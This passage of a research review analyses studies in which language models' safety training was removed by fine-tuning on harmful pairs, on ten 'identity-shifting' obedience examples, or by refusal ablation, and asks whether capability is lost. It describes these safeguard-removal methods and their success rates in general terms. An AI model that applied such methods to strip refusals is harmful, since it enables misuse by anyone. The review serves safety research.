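The shadow-alignment results also fit this explanation poorly. InternLM and the two Baichuan models gained between 5.5 and 8.3 points on BBH, but each lost 0.2 points on MMLU, the test on which Bekbayev and colleagues had found the clearer benefit. The two Llama-2 models were the only ones that originally refused every harmful test question. If safety training had held back the models' ability, these two would be the most likely to improve, yet their BBH scores fell slightly, from 40.2 to 39.8 and from 49.7 to 48.6. A change in answer format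 seems at least as plausible a cause of the other models' BBH gains.

The premise that safety training can reduce ability has better support. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 1,000 safety examples. Its average accuracy on three hard tests of science and mathematics fell from 63.4 to 56.3 per cent when the examples contained long reasoning, and to 32.5 per cent when they contained a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal.

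Much of that loss may come from the way the examples are written. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model on the same kind of short refusals, which cut its average accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7 per cent, and the average safety score was 96.3 per cent instead of 99.5. Rewriting therefore avoided about three-quarters of the loss with little change in how safely the model behaved. This suggests that teaching a model to refuse need not reduce its ability much, in which case removing the refusals can restore only a little.

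### Llama 2-Chat 70B and its successors

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports a second before-and-after test, on a model more than five times as large as any in the shadow-alignment study. The researchers used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the altered one refused five.

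Its MMLU score rose from 62 to 63 per cent, and its score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, rose from 82 to 83 per cent. The team also altered Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and its scores fell slightly, from 68.3 to 67.6 per cent on MMLU and from 85.9 to 85.3 per cent on HellaSwag. Sampling error could account for all four changes.

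This strengthens the case that knowledge survives in a larger model, but both tests are multiple-choice. The training set was also not especially small. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, puts it at about 5,000 pairs, fifty times as many as Yang and colleagues used. Lermen and colleagues withheld the data to prevent misuse, which is sensible but also prevents outsiders from examining how its content affected the result.

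Volkov applied the same approach to Llama 3 and concluded that the altered models performed about as well as the originals. MMLU scores support this, falling 0.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and rising 2.0 for the 70-billion-parameter one, but mathematics scores do not. On GSM8K, the smaller model fell from 76.0 to 67.6 per cent and the larger from 91.6 to 87.0, for a retained helpfulness of 0.89 and 0.95. The smaller model's average over six tests dropped by only 1.5 points because a gain of 4.5 on a test of ambiguous pronouns offset about half of its loss in mathematics.

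Refusal ablation uses no completions, so it can partly check whether training caused these losses. In mathematics, the ablated 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.4 per cent, also below its original, but the ablated 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.5 per cent, slightly above its original. The larger model's score therefore fell only with training. However, Volkov estimated each score from a small selection of questions, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence.

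Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar test with 340 harmful pairs through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The share of harmful requests that GPT-4 answered rose from 6.8 to 94.9 per cent. Its scores fell on four of five ordinary tests: from 82.0 to 81.3 on MMLU, from 53.3 to 51.4 on a collection of human exams, from 85.1 to 82.1 on ambiguous pronouns and from 37 to 35 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. On the fifth, a truthfulness test, its score rose from 98.5 to 99.6, but this score measures how informative the answers were, regardless of whether they were true. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model kept its usefulness. The starting GSM8K score of 37 per cent is suspiciously low for GPT-4, which suggests that the test did not elicit its full ability.

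Across the studies, every model that could already solve a reasonable share of the mathematics problems became worse at them, a pattern that none of the papers mentions. In the shadow-alignment study, GSM8K scores fell in seven of the eight models, by up to 3.0 points. They also fell in both Llama 3 models and in GPT-4. The exceptions were Falcon and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Zhan and colleagues also altered, and both had scored below 5 per cent beforehand. The ten models whose scores fell had a retained helpfulness between 0.89 and 0.99, with a median of about 0.95.

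Most of these falls are individually within sampling error. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the difference between two mid-range scores has a margin of error of nearly four points. But all ten scores fell, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the changes were random and independent. They are not fully independent, because seven of the models trained on the same pairs, and picking out one test after seeing the results exaggerates the pattern. Even so, a loss of around 5 per cent in multi-step mathematics describes these experiments better than no loss.

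### Limits of the design

A before-and-after test measures the effect of the whole training procedure, so it cannot show whether the harmful content of the data caused any loss. To find out, a team would have to train a second copy of the same model, in the same way, on an equal number of harmless pairs with answers of similar length and style. If both copies' mathematics scores fell by 5 per cent, the harmful content would not be the cause. Yang and colleagues varied the number of pairs and the categories of harm, but always trained on harmful data. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare training answers from different models.

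Yang and colleagues also did not repeat the training. They generated the answers to their harmful questions three times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's choice of words but not in its training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of randomness in training in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on identical ordinary instructions, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. After the same amount of training, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. They note that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost of computing.

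*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) likewise reports large fluctuations in the harmfulness of two Qwen models during training on certain datasets. Both papers measured variation in safety, so neither shows how much ordinary test scores vary. This problem is minor for a rise in violation rate from 0 to near 99 per cent, which is far larger than any such fluctuation, but serious for a one-point change in average ability.

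The last gap is in testing long or difficult work, where small losses in reliability accumulate over many steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability 0.97 before safety removal and 0.96 afterwards, and that a single mistake ruins the result. On an eight-step problem, its success rate falls from 0.78 to 0.72, a retained helpfulness of 0.92. On a fifty-step task, its success rate falls from 0.22 to 0.13, a retained helpfulness of 0.60. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true effect may be smaller, but short tests would still understate the loss.

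The models of 2023 could complete few long tasks, so a test of long tasks would have had little to measure. Harder tests are also noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across repeated runs of the same models on reasoning tests. The variation was most severe on two mathematics competitions with only 30 and 40 questions. A team would need to repeat tests of that size many times to detect a loss of 5 per cent.

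## Side-by-side comparisons of harmful, obedience and ordinary data

Several teams have made a comparison that the before-and-after tests lacked, by training copies of the same model on harmful and on harmless data.

### Three kinds of data and two models

In a 2023 study of Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues compared harmful pairs, identity-shifting data and ordinary instructions. The harmful pairs came from Anthropic's collection of red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. The ordinary data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two sets of everyday instructions. For Llama-2 only, the team also used LLaVA-Instruct, a set for models that process images as well as text.

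The identity-shifting data consists of only ten examples, which the team wrote by hand. In half of them, the model declares that it is an obedient agent with a new name and will not judge its instructions. In the other half, it carries out an everyday request, such as explaining gravity, after a fixed opening phrase. None of the automatic filters the team tried flagged any of the ten.

Qi and colleagues measured safety by giving each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, which means full compliance. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human raters' scores. The team measured general quality with MT-Bench.

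| Training data | Harmfulness rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Harmfulness rate, Llama-2-7b-Chat (%) | MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful pairs, five passes | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 | 8.00 → 7.46 |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, ten passes | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 | 8.00 → 6.62 |
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 | 8.00 → 6.68 |
| Dolly, one pass | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 | no score |
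| LLaVA-Instruct, one pass | not trained | 0 → 18.8 | not trained |

The starting harmfulness rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. Ten identity-shifting examples did nearly as much damage to safety as a hundred harmful pairs, but GPT-3.5 Turbo needed many passes through them. Its harmfulness rate was 7.3 per cent after three passes and 49.1 per cent after five. Ordinary instructions did much less damage. The pattern was similar on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, where GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 85.0 per cent of requests after the harmful pairs, 86.9 per cent after the identity-shifting data and 20.2 per cent after Alpaca.

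### General quality after each kind of data

Training on the harmful pairs lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a test of general quality, by 0.54 points, compared with 1.38 for the identity-shifting data and 1.32 for Alpaca. Qi and colleagues call the first loss slight and the other two non-trivial. After training on the identity-shifting data, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about the same as Llama-2-13b-chat, a much weaker open model that scores 6.65. They report no MT-Bench scores for Dolly or for any altered version of Llama-2.

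The large loss from identity-shifting data fits the prediction from Chen and colleagues' overlap result, since these examples pair everyday requests with unusual answers. The amount of data cannot explain the loss, because ten passes through ten examples make 100 presentations, compared with 500 for the harmful pairs and about 50,000 for Alpaca. Repetition might explain part of it, because ten passes through very similar examples encourage a model to copy them closely. If the examples' fixed opening phrase or terse style carried over into the MT-Bench answers, GPT-4 would probably have marked them down.

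Fine-tuning on Alpaca made GPT-3.5 Turbo less helpful because it trained the model to imitate answers worse than its own. Qi and colleagues expected this loss, since the model's quality came from better instruction training than a public dataset could offer. A 13-billion-parameter model that learned to follow instructions from Alpaca scores only 4.53 on MT-Bench.

The team also tested the version trained on harmful pairs on seven legal tasks. It improved on the three that require free-text answers and got worse on the four with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. For example, its score for predicting a missing citation rose from 3.8 to 7.5 per cent, while its score on a yes-or-no test of legal causality fell from 70.9 to 59.8 per cent. Safety removal can therefore hurt short, fixed answers more than free-text ones, at least in one model on one set of tasks.

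Qi and colleagues also treat the high harmfulness rates as evidence of quality, since only answers that fulfil the request score a 5. But an answer can fulfil the request and still be wrong. They acknowledge that judging how practical the harmful answers are would take experts in each field.

### The missing scores for Llama-2

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on a defence against safety removal, fills part of the gap. It followed the same set-up with 100 harmful examples and with Alpaca, and tested the altered versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat on MT-Bench. The original model scored 6.31, compared with 4.54 after training on the harmful examples and 5.06 after training on Alpaca. These runs trained a small set of added weights. Training all the model's weights on the harmful examples gave a slightly lower score of 4.33.

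Llama-2 lost 1.77 points after training on harmful data and 1.25 after training on Alpaca. Both runs made five passes through the data, so the Alpaca version was trained on about 500 times as many examples and still lost less. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that harmful pairs can be especially damaging. It does not show that their harmfulness caused the larger loss, because answers from red-teaming conversations also differ from Alpaca's in authorship and style.

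In the same paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 5.18 to 5.85 after training on the harmful examples. This contrary result is hard to trust because the model's original score was more than a point below that of the older Llama-2, which suggests that the test understated its ability. Hsu and colleagues give no Alpaca result for Llama-3. Training on Alpaca hardly weakened the model's refusals with settings suited to the task, and more forceful settings badly reduced its usefulness.

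### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 come from a single run for each kind of data, so they cannot establish which order is typical. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* repeats the comparison on six Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Dombrowski and colleagues trained one copy of each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, which they describe as high-quality, another on 50 benign examples, and a third on 1,000 benign examples. They also applied refusal ablation.

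The benign data in this study come from a public collection for safety research, filtered to keep only safe answers. Many of the examples are harmful requests followed by explicit refusals, so they differ from ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca. Training on them still weakened refusals. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with almost none of the requests about biological weapons. It complied with 74 per cent after training on the 50 benign examples and 86 per cent after the 1,000, compared with 73 per cent after the harmful pairs.

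The Llama-3 models' scores on the multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology hardly changed. None moved by more than one percentage point after training on the harmful pairs, and the largest fall after benign data was three points. Some Qwen models lost more. The smallest fell from 51 to 45 per cent in biology after the harmful pairs. In the cybersecurity part of the same test, the 1,000 benign examples lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 61 to 53 per cent and the 72-billion-parameter model's from 63 to 54, while the harmful pairs lowered each score by one point.

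The quality of written answers fell much more. The team asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate the answers. The table gives the ratings out of 100.

| Model | Original | Refusal ablation | 51 harmful pairs | 50 benign examples | 1,000 benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80 | 81 | 58 | 65 | 73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89 | 87 | 74 | 73 | 76 |
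| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 92 | 70 | 83 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97 | 98 | 84 | 87 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97 | none | 92 | 91 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69 | none | 55 | 56 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87 | 82 | 69 | 68 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 93 | 88 | 87 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95 | 94 | 88 | 83 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97 | 97 | 89 | 86 | 84 |

All 33 fine-tuned copies scored below their originals. Dombrowski and colleagues report a typical loss of 10 to 30 points, but the scores they list show losses of 5 to 23 points, generally smaller in the larger models. Averaged over the 11 models, retained helpfulness was 0.85 after fine-tuning on the harmful pairs and 0.87 after fine-tuning on either set of benign examples.

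Llama-3.1-8B shows the contrast between the two tests most clearly. After training on the harmful pairs, it still answered 73 per cent of the biology questions correctly, the same as before, while its trivia rating fell from 93 to 70. Both tests mostly measure recall of facts, so a general loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain the lower rating. Since the biology test does not require the model to write anything, it is more probable that the model had become worse at turning what it knew into an answer, or had started to write answers that the judge liked less.

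### Refusal ablation as a control

Fine-tuning stopped the copies from refusing and also taught them to imitate new completions. Either change could lower the trivia rating. Refusal ablation makes only the first change, so it can show whether losing refusals alone makes answers worse.

Losing refusals apparently does not in itself make a model's answers worse. Dombrowski and colleagues produced ablated versions of nine models, whose trivia scores fell by an average of 0.9 points. The same models lost an average of 13.6 points after fine-tuning on the harmful pairs and 12.2 after fine-tuning on the 50 benign examples. In all nine, the ablated version complied with more of the requests about biological weapons than any of the fine-tuned versions did. If the loss of refusals had caused the drop in scores, the ablated models should have lost the most.

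The ablation control is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning does, because the method itself partly protects good answers to harmless questions. It accepts a candidate direction in the model's internal activity only if removing that direction leaves the output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning had no comparable safeguard. The control also has gaps at both ends of the size range, since no direction passed this check for the smallest Qwen model and the team could not produce a good ablated version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

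Ablation therefore shows that a model can lose its refusals and keep its quality. Other kinds of fine-tuning might also preserve quality, because the fine-tuned models' loss could come from the particular completions in these datasets. A fairer comparison would add a fine-tuned copy whose training also penalised changes in its answers to harmless prompts.

The difference between the methods is large for someone assessing an open model. For Llama-3.1-8B in biology, effective dangerous capability (compliance times accuracy) is 0.53 after training on the harmful pairs and 0.73 after ablation, even before allowing for the poorer writing.

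### How far to trust the trivia ratings

The trivia test has only 100 questions. If each answer were scored as simply good or bad, the margin of error would be about five points for a rating of 93 and about nine for a rating of 70. Llama-3.1-8B's fall of 23 points is well outside that range, while the largest Llama's fall of five points could be chance. But chance cannot plausibly explain a fall in all 33 cases, especially when the ablated models' ratings hardly changed on the same questions.

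A more serious problem is that a lower rating may not mean a less useful answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only judge, and Dombrowski and colleagues describe the test in one place as measuring quality and in another as measuring coherence. The style of the training data could affect either. In the harmful pairs they publish, the answer agrees to help, offers a little advice and then asks the user for more information. A model that picked up this habit might answer a trivia question with another question, or with less detail than before, and be rated lower even if it knew the answer. The ablated models had no such style to copy, so the control cannot rule this out.

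*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) provides evidence of such effects in a different kind of automatic judge, a safety classifier used to flag unsafe answers. After Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, was fine-tuned on harmless instructions, the share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that the classifier flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 per cent. Three native speakers, who did not know which model had written which answer, also found a rise, but only about 40 to 75 per cent as large. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the classifier flagged also rose, by 5.5 percentage points. Some of these extra flags may be justified, since the prompts were designed to look unsafe and nobody read the answers, but the increase suggests that the classifier was reacting partly to style.

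If the trivia ratings had a bias of that size, only 40 per cent of the average 13.6-point loss would be real. That would leave about five points, still well above the 0.9 points lost to ablation. This is only an illustration, because a safety classifier and a judge of quality may err in different ways. Human raters would give a better estimate of the real loss, but Dombrowski and colleagues did not use any for this test.

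### Ordinary data in several languages

Nikkumbh and colleagues also measured general quality, and their result complements the ablation control. They trained Tiny Aya Global three times on 1,800 harmless examples, a third each in English, Korean and Chinese. Another language model scored its answers to 300 new prompts of the same kind on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 6.32 to 5.89, so the training made the model worse at the kind of task it was trained on. The score also fell when the team compared answers of similar length, so length does not fully explain the drop.

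The model kept most of its refusals after this training. In English, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 5.3 points from 71.1 per cent. Training on these harmless instructions still reduced the quality of its answers, whereas ablation removes nearly all refusals with almost no loss of quality. The loss of refusals is therefore unlikely to be what makes answers worse.

In a second experiment, the team trained the same model to summarise news articles in one sentence. Its score for word overlap with reference summaries rose by 8.2 points, partly because its summaries became shorter and closer to the required format, but its general score fell by 0.45. Someone who tested only the summaries would have concluded that the training had made the model more helpful.

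The largest study of ordinary multilingual data is less informative about helpfulness. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages. They trained six small models on each version, repeating each combination three times, and compared each model's compliance with harmful requests to its score on a shortened MMLU.

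Compliance and MMLU scores had no consistent relationship. They tended to rise together in Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, but in Llama-3.2-1B compliance rose as MMLU scores fell. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that changes in safety are largely independent of changes in ability. This is weaker evidence that ability survives than it seems, because a short multiple-choice test can miss the loss of written quality that Dombrowski and colleagues found.

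The clearest case of damage that Hawkins and colleagues report is in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model. After training on the Hindi examples, its compliance with harmful requests in English fell from 83.2 to 36.5 per cent. But it also complied with fewer harmless requests, which they interpret as a sign that the model was collapsing. A lower harmfulness score therefore doesn't always mean that a model has retained its refusals.

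The study also shows how much the form of the data can matter when the content stays the same. After training on the English version of the data, Qwen3-0.6B complied with 69.8 per cent of the English requests, almost twice the figure for the Hindi version. Native speakers judged only 1 per cent of the Hindi translations they checked to be inaccurate, so mistranslation is an unlikely cause. The experiment does not isolate style or language in a way that carries over to harmful pairs, but it suggests that not every difference between two datasets should be attributed to their subject matter.

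### The share of the loss due to harmful content

The best available estimate of the effect of harmful content comes from the toolkit's 51 harmful and 50 benign examples, because the two sets are almost equal in size and Dombrowski and colleagues trained the same 11 models on each. Trivia ratings fell by an average of 12.8 points after training on the harmful examples and 11.7 points after training on the benign ones. If the sets differed only in the harmfulness of their content, that harmfulness would account for 1.1 points of the 12.8-point loss, or less than a tenth.

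Assuming the 11 models are independent, the margin of error is about 3.4 points either way, so the true difference could be as high as 4.5 points, roughly a third of the loss, or slightly below zero. The difference also varied by model family, with the Llama models losing 3.5 points more from harmful pairs than from the benign examples and the Qwen models losing 1.8 points less.

Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of the Llama difference. It lost 23 points after training on the harmful pairs and 10 after training on the benign examples, and the average difference across the other ten models disappears. One run of each kind is not enough to tell whether this model is especially sensitive to harmful content or the training happened to go badly.

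The MT-Bench results are also inconclusive about whether harmful or ordinary data lowers scores more. Training on harmful pairs lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score less than training on Alpaca did, but it lowered Llama-2-7b-Chat's score more. The amounts of training differed so much in those comparisons that they are a poor basis for estimating the effect of the data's content. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model in these studies with a general-quality score after training on identity-shifting data, so the apparent large drop from that data comes from one training run.

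Even the estimate of 1.1 points may not measure harmfulness alone. The toolkit's benign set includes many refusals, while its harmful answers comply and tend to ask for more details, so the two sets also differ in style. The toolkit tuned the training settings separately for each model and dataset as well. On this evidence, harmless data would probably have caused most of the same loss in written quality, and no experiment here shows that harmful content adds to that loss.

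## Experiments that change who wrote the answers

Training on harmless pairs would probably cause most of the same loss of quality as training on harmful pairs, so the quality and wording of the answers are more likely causes than their subject. A model could get worse by imitating poor answers. Even excellent answers could make it worse if they differ from the text it would normally produce, a problem known as distribution mismatch.

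Testing these explanations means separating an answer's correctness, its style (length, format and tone) and its authorship, which is whether the model being trained or someone else wrote it. Authorship has no effect of its own, because the training loss depends only on the tokens. But it is a rough guide to distribution mismatch, since a model usually assigns higher probability to its own writing than to other people's.

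### The low-entropy suggestion

The shadow-alignment study contains an early version of the idea that familiar text does less damage. Yang and colleagues used an older OpenAI model to write their harmful answers, partly because machine-written text has low entropy (its wording is fairly predictable) and so should be easier to learn without harming the trained model's abilities. They did not train a model on human-written answers to the same questions, so they did not test this.

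The argument also overlooks that the training loss includes the text's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model as well as its entropy, and the divergence can be large even if the entropy is low. If an author always opens with the same phrase, and the model gives that phrase a probability of 0.1, the author's choice has zero entropy but the model's loss on it is 2.3 nats. Machine-written text should therefore do less damage only if it resembles what the model being trained would write.

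### Ordinary questions with the model's own answers

Fraser and colleagues tested how training a model on its own answers affects its safety. They took 14,624 questions from each of two ordinary datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and had Llama-3.2-1B answer them. They then trained the model on these answers five times, with different random seeds, and gave the trained copies 440 unsafe requests.

For both datasets, copies trained on the model's own answers fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than copies trained on the original answers. One pass through the self-written Dolly answers made the model slightly safer than before training. Further passes left it slightly less safe, though training on the original answers reduced its safety much more.

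This comparison separates the effect of new text from the effects of the training method. Any series of weight updates might weaken refusals, and so might the low-rank method or the weight compression that the team used to save memory. Both sets of runs shared these features, along with the questions and the number of examples. If the training method had caused most of the damage, safety should have fallen by about as much in both sets. Most of the damage must therefore have come from something in the original answers that was new to the model.

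The "something new" could still be the content, the style or both. A model with only a billion parameters gets many questions wrong, so the answers it wrote were probably also less correct than the originals.

Fraser and colleagues describe the original answers in both datasets as human-written, but this is wrong for Alpaca. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) report in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, another older OpenAI model. Machine-written answers therefore also weakened the model's safety, which counts against the simplest reading of the low-entropy suggestion.

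The experiment measured only safety, so it provides no direct evidence about helpfulness. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score but be useless. A model that keeps its refusals has probably changed less in other ways too, but only tests on ordinary tasks can confirm that.

### The same comparison with helpfulness measured

Yang, Pang and colleagues had already run such tests on Llama-2-7b-chat. They showed the model each question with its original answer and asked it to write its own version. They trained one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003. Before this training, the model won 66.0 per cent of these comparisons and responded safely to 99.8 per cent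 of harmful requests.

| Training data | Win rate, original answers (%) | Win rate, rewritten answers (%) | Safe responses, original answers (%) | Safe responses, rewritten answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 22.1 | 61.6 | 81.7 | 96.4 |
| Alpaca | 27.6 | 65.1 | 86.5 | 96.2 |
| LIMA | 41.3 | 59.4 | 81.4 | 94.4 |
| OpenHermes | 65.3 | 72.9 | 91.5 | 96.0 |

With Alpaca, retained helpfulness was 0.42 after training on the original answers and 0.99 after training on the rewritten ones. With Dolly, it rose from 0.33 to 0.93, or to 0.87 with a slightly different rewriting prompt.

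The OpenHermes result does not fit the explanation that these figures seem to support, that training on unfamiliar text makes a model less helpful. GPT-4 wrote most of that dataset, and the team used 20,000 examples from it, ten times as many as from Alpaca or Dolly. If unfamiliar wording were enough to make a model less helpful, the original OpenHermes answers should have lowered the win rate at least as much as the others did, but they lowered it by less than a point. Training on the original answers in MagiCoder, a set of programming problems, even raised it to 76.5 per cent.

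The quality of the training answers explains this better. A model trained on Alpaca learns to write like text-davinci-003, and AlpacaEval then compares its answers with text-davinci-003's own. A perfect imitation would win about half the comparisons, and an imperfect one would win fewer. GPT-4's answers are much better ones to copy. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' explanation of why GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse after training on Alpaca.

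GPT-4's preferences as a judge cannot account for the whole loss, because the model also did worse on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Its score fell from 29.4 to 15.9 per cent after training on the original Dolly answers, but only to 26.3 per cent after training on the rewritten ones. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed with either version.

### Wrong answers in the model's own words

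Rewriting an answer can change its quality as well as its wording. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Python programming problems and tested them on other skills. Some copies learned from the problems' reference solutions, and others from solutions the model had written itself. One self-written set contained only correct solutions, and another contained only wrong ones.

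| Training answers | Python (%) | Science questions (%) | School mathematics (%) | Database queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.3 | 78.2 | 72.6 | 20.6 |
| Reference solutions | 57.9 | 59.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Own solutions, all correct | 60.6 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 19.9 |
| Own solutions, all wrong | 56.1 | 80.2 | 77.0 | 18.8 |

Training the model on wrong answers in its own words did almost no harm to its other skills, but training it on correct answers in someone else's words harmed them a great deal. In school mathematics, retained helpfulness was 1.06 after training on the wrong solutions and 0.25 after training on the reference solutions. The correctness of the answers therefore cannot explain why the model kept these skills.

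The correctness of the training solutions may have affected the skill being trained. The copy trained on wrong solutions scored 4.5 points lower in Python than the copy trained on correct ones, but with only 378 test problems, a gap of that size could be chance. A smaller Google model, Gemma-2-2B, scored about the same after training on either set.

Wu and colleagues attribute the damage from the reference solutions to tokens the model considered improbable. To test this, they trained on the same solutions but excluded the least probable tokens, a little over a fifth of the total, from the training loss. Llama's average drop in performance on the other tasks shrank from 34.7 per cent to 0.2 per cent, while excluding random tokens did not help it. This is good evidence that authorship matters because of the mismatch between the solutions and what the model itself would write. Gemma's results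 are less clear, because excluding a random quarter of the tokens reduced its drop from 38.2 to 8.6 per cent. Much of the benefit for Gemma may have come from learning less of each solution.

The losses also depend on the test and on how intense the training is. The mathematics test counts an answer only if the final number follows a particular marker. A model trained to reply with bare code may omit the marker even if it can still solve the problem, so the fall to 18.5 per cent probably overstates the loss of ability. Much gentler training on the same reference solutions cut Llama's average loss to 1.6 per cent.

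Low-quality completions may still matter for safety removal. A model trained on vague or mistaken answers to harmful requests might answer such requests just as poorly while keeping its scores on harmless tasks, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. The Safety Gap Toolkit describes its harmful answers as high-quality, but it includes no models trained on poor ones for comparison. The Python results only weakly support this worry, since wrong answers had a small and uncertain effect on the trained skill.

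### Safety data in the model's own words

Teaching a model to refuse, the reverse of safety removal, also reduces its abilities more when the training answers come from outside the model. As described earlier, Xie and colleagues found that a set of short, fixed refusals did much less damage to the reasoning model s1.1-7B when the model first rewrote the examples. They made the same comparison with two other safety datasets and with a larger model.

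| Model and safety dataset | Before training (%) | Data as supplied (%) | Data rewritten by the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| s1.1-32B, short refusals | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 |

The averages for the smaller model cover GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH500 (competition mathematics), GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. For the larger model, 30 competition problems replace MMLU-Pro. The short refusals lowered scores most in competition mathematics, where the smaller model fell from 81.4 per cent to 10.2 per cent with the supplied data and to 65.6 per cent with the rewritten data.

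In another test, the team kept the number of short refusals at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0 per cent when none were rewritten to 66.4 per cent when all were. The amount of training data cannot explain this rise.

Style probably explains much of it. The short refusals repeat one line of reasoning, and every example in R1-ACT follows the same three steps, while STAR-1 contains longer reasoning based on written safety policies. Rewriting recovered 30 points with the short refusals and 21 with R1-ACT, but only 3 with STAR-1. Having a model reword a stock phrase hundreds of times makes the data less repetitive as well as changing its author, and either change could protect the model's reasoning.

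Some of the measured loss is also probably not a loss of reasoning ability. After training on R1-ACT as supplied, the model scored 4.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score about 10. A score that low suggests that answers were unfinished or in the wrong format. The model had at most 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and final answer together, and even before safety training it scored only 28.7 per cent, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

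In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) later found a much smaller advantage for self-written safety data. They trained one version of each of five reasoning models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on examples written by a larger outside model, and another version on examples the model had written itself. Across the five models, the average score on mathematics, science and coding tests was 68.3 per cent before training, 63.8 after training on the outside examples and 64.8 after training on the self-written ones. The self-written examples preserved more ability in only three of the five models. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B scored 57.6 per cent after training on its own examples, compared with 59.8 after training on the outside ones.

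The gap may be smaller partly because the outside examples already contained long reasoning, written by another model in DeepSeek's R1-Distill series. They were probably more familiar to these models than short stock refusals were to s1.1-7B. Training on self-written examples also made the models safer for a similar loss of ability. On average, models trained on their own examples still gave harmful answers to 17 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 41 per cent for those trained on the outside examples.

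Fu and colleagues got better results with a third method, which trains the model on answers it writes during training. A frozen copy of the original model, given extra safety instructions, supplies a correction for each token. The average ability score was 67.9 per cent, almost the same as before training, and the rate of harmful answers fell to 12 per cent. This fits the earlier suggestion that self-written answers stop matching a model as its weights change. However, the method also replaces simple imitation with a different training signal, so using fresh answers may not be the only reason it worked better.

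### Retraining a model to answer again

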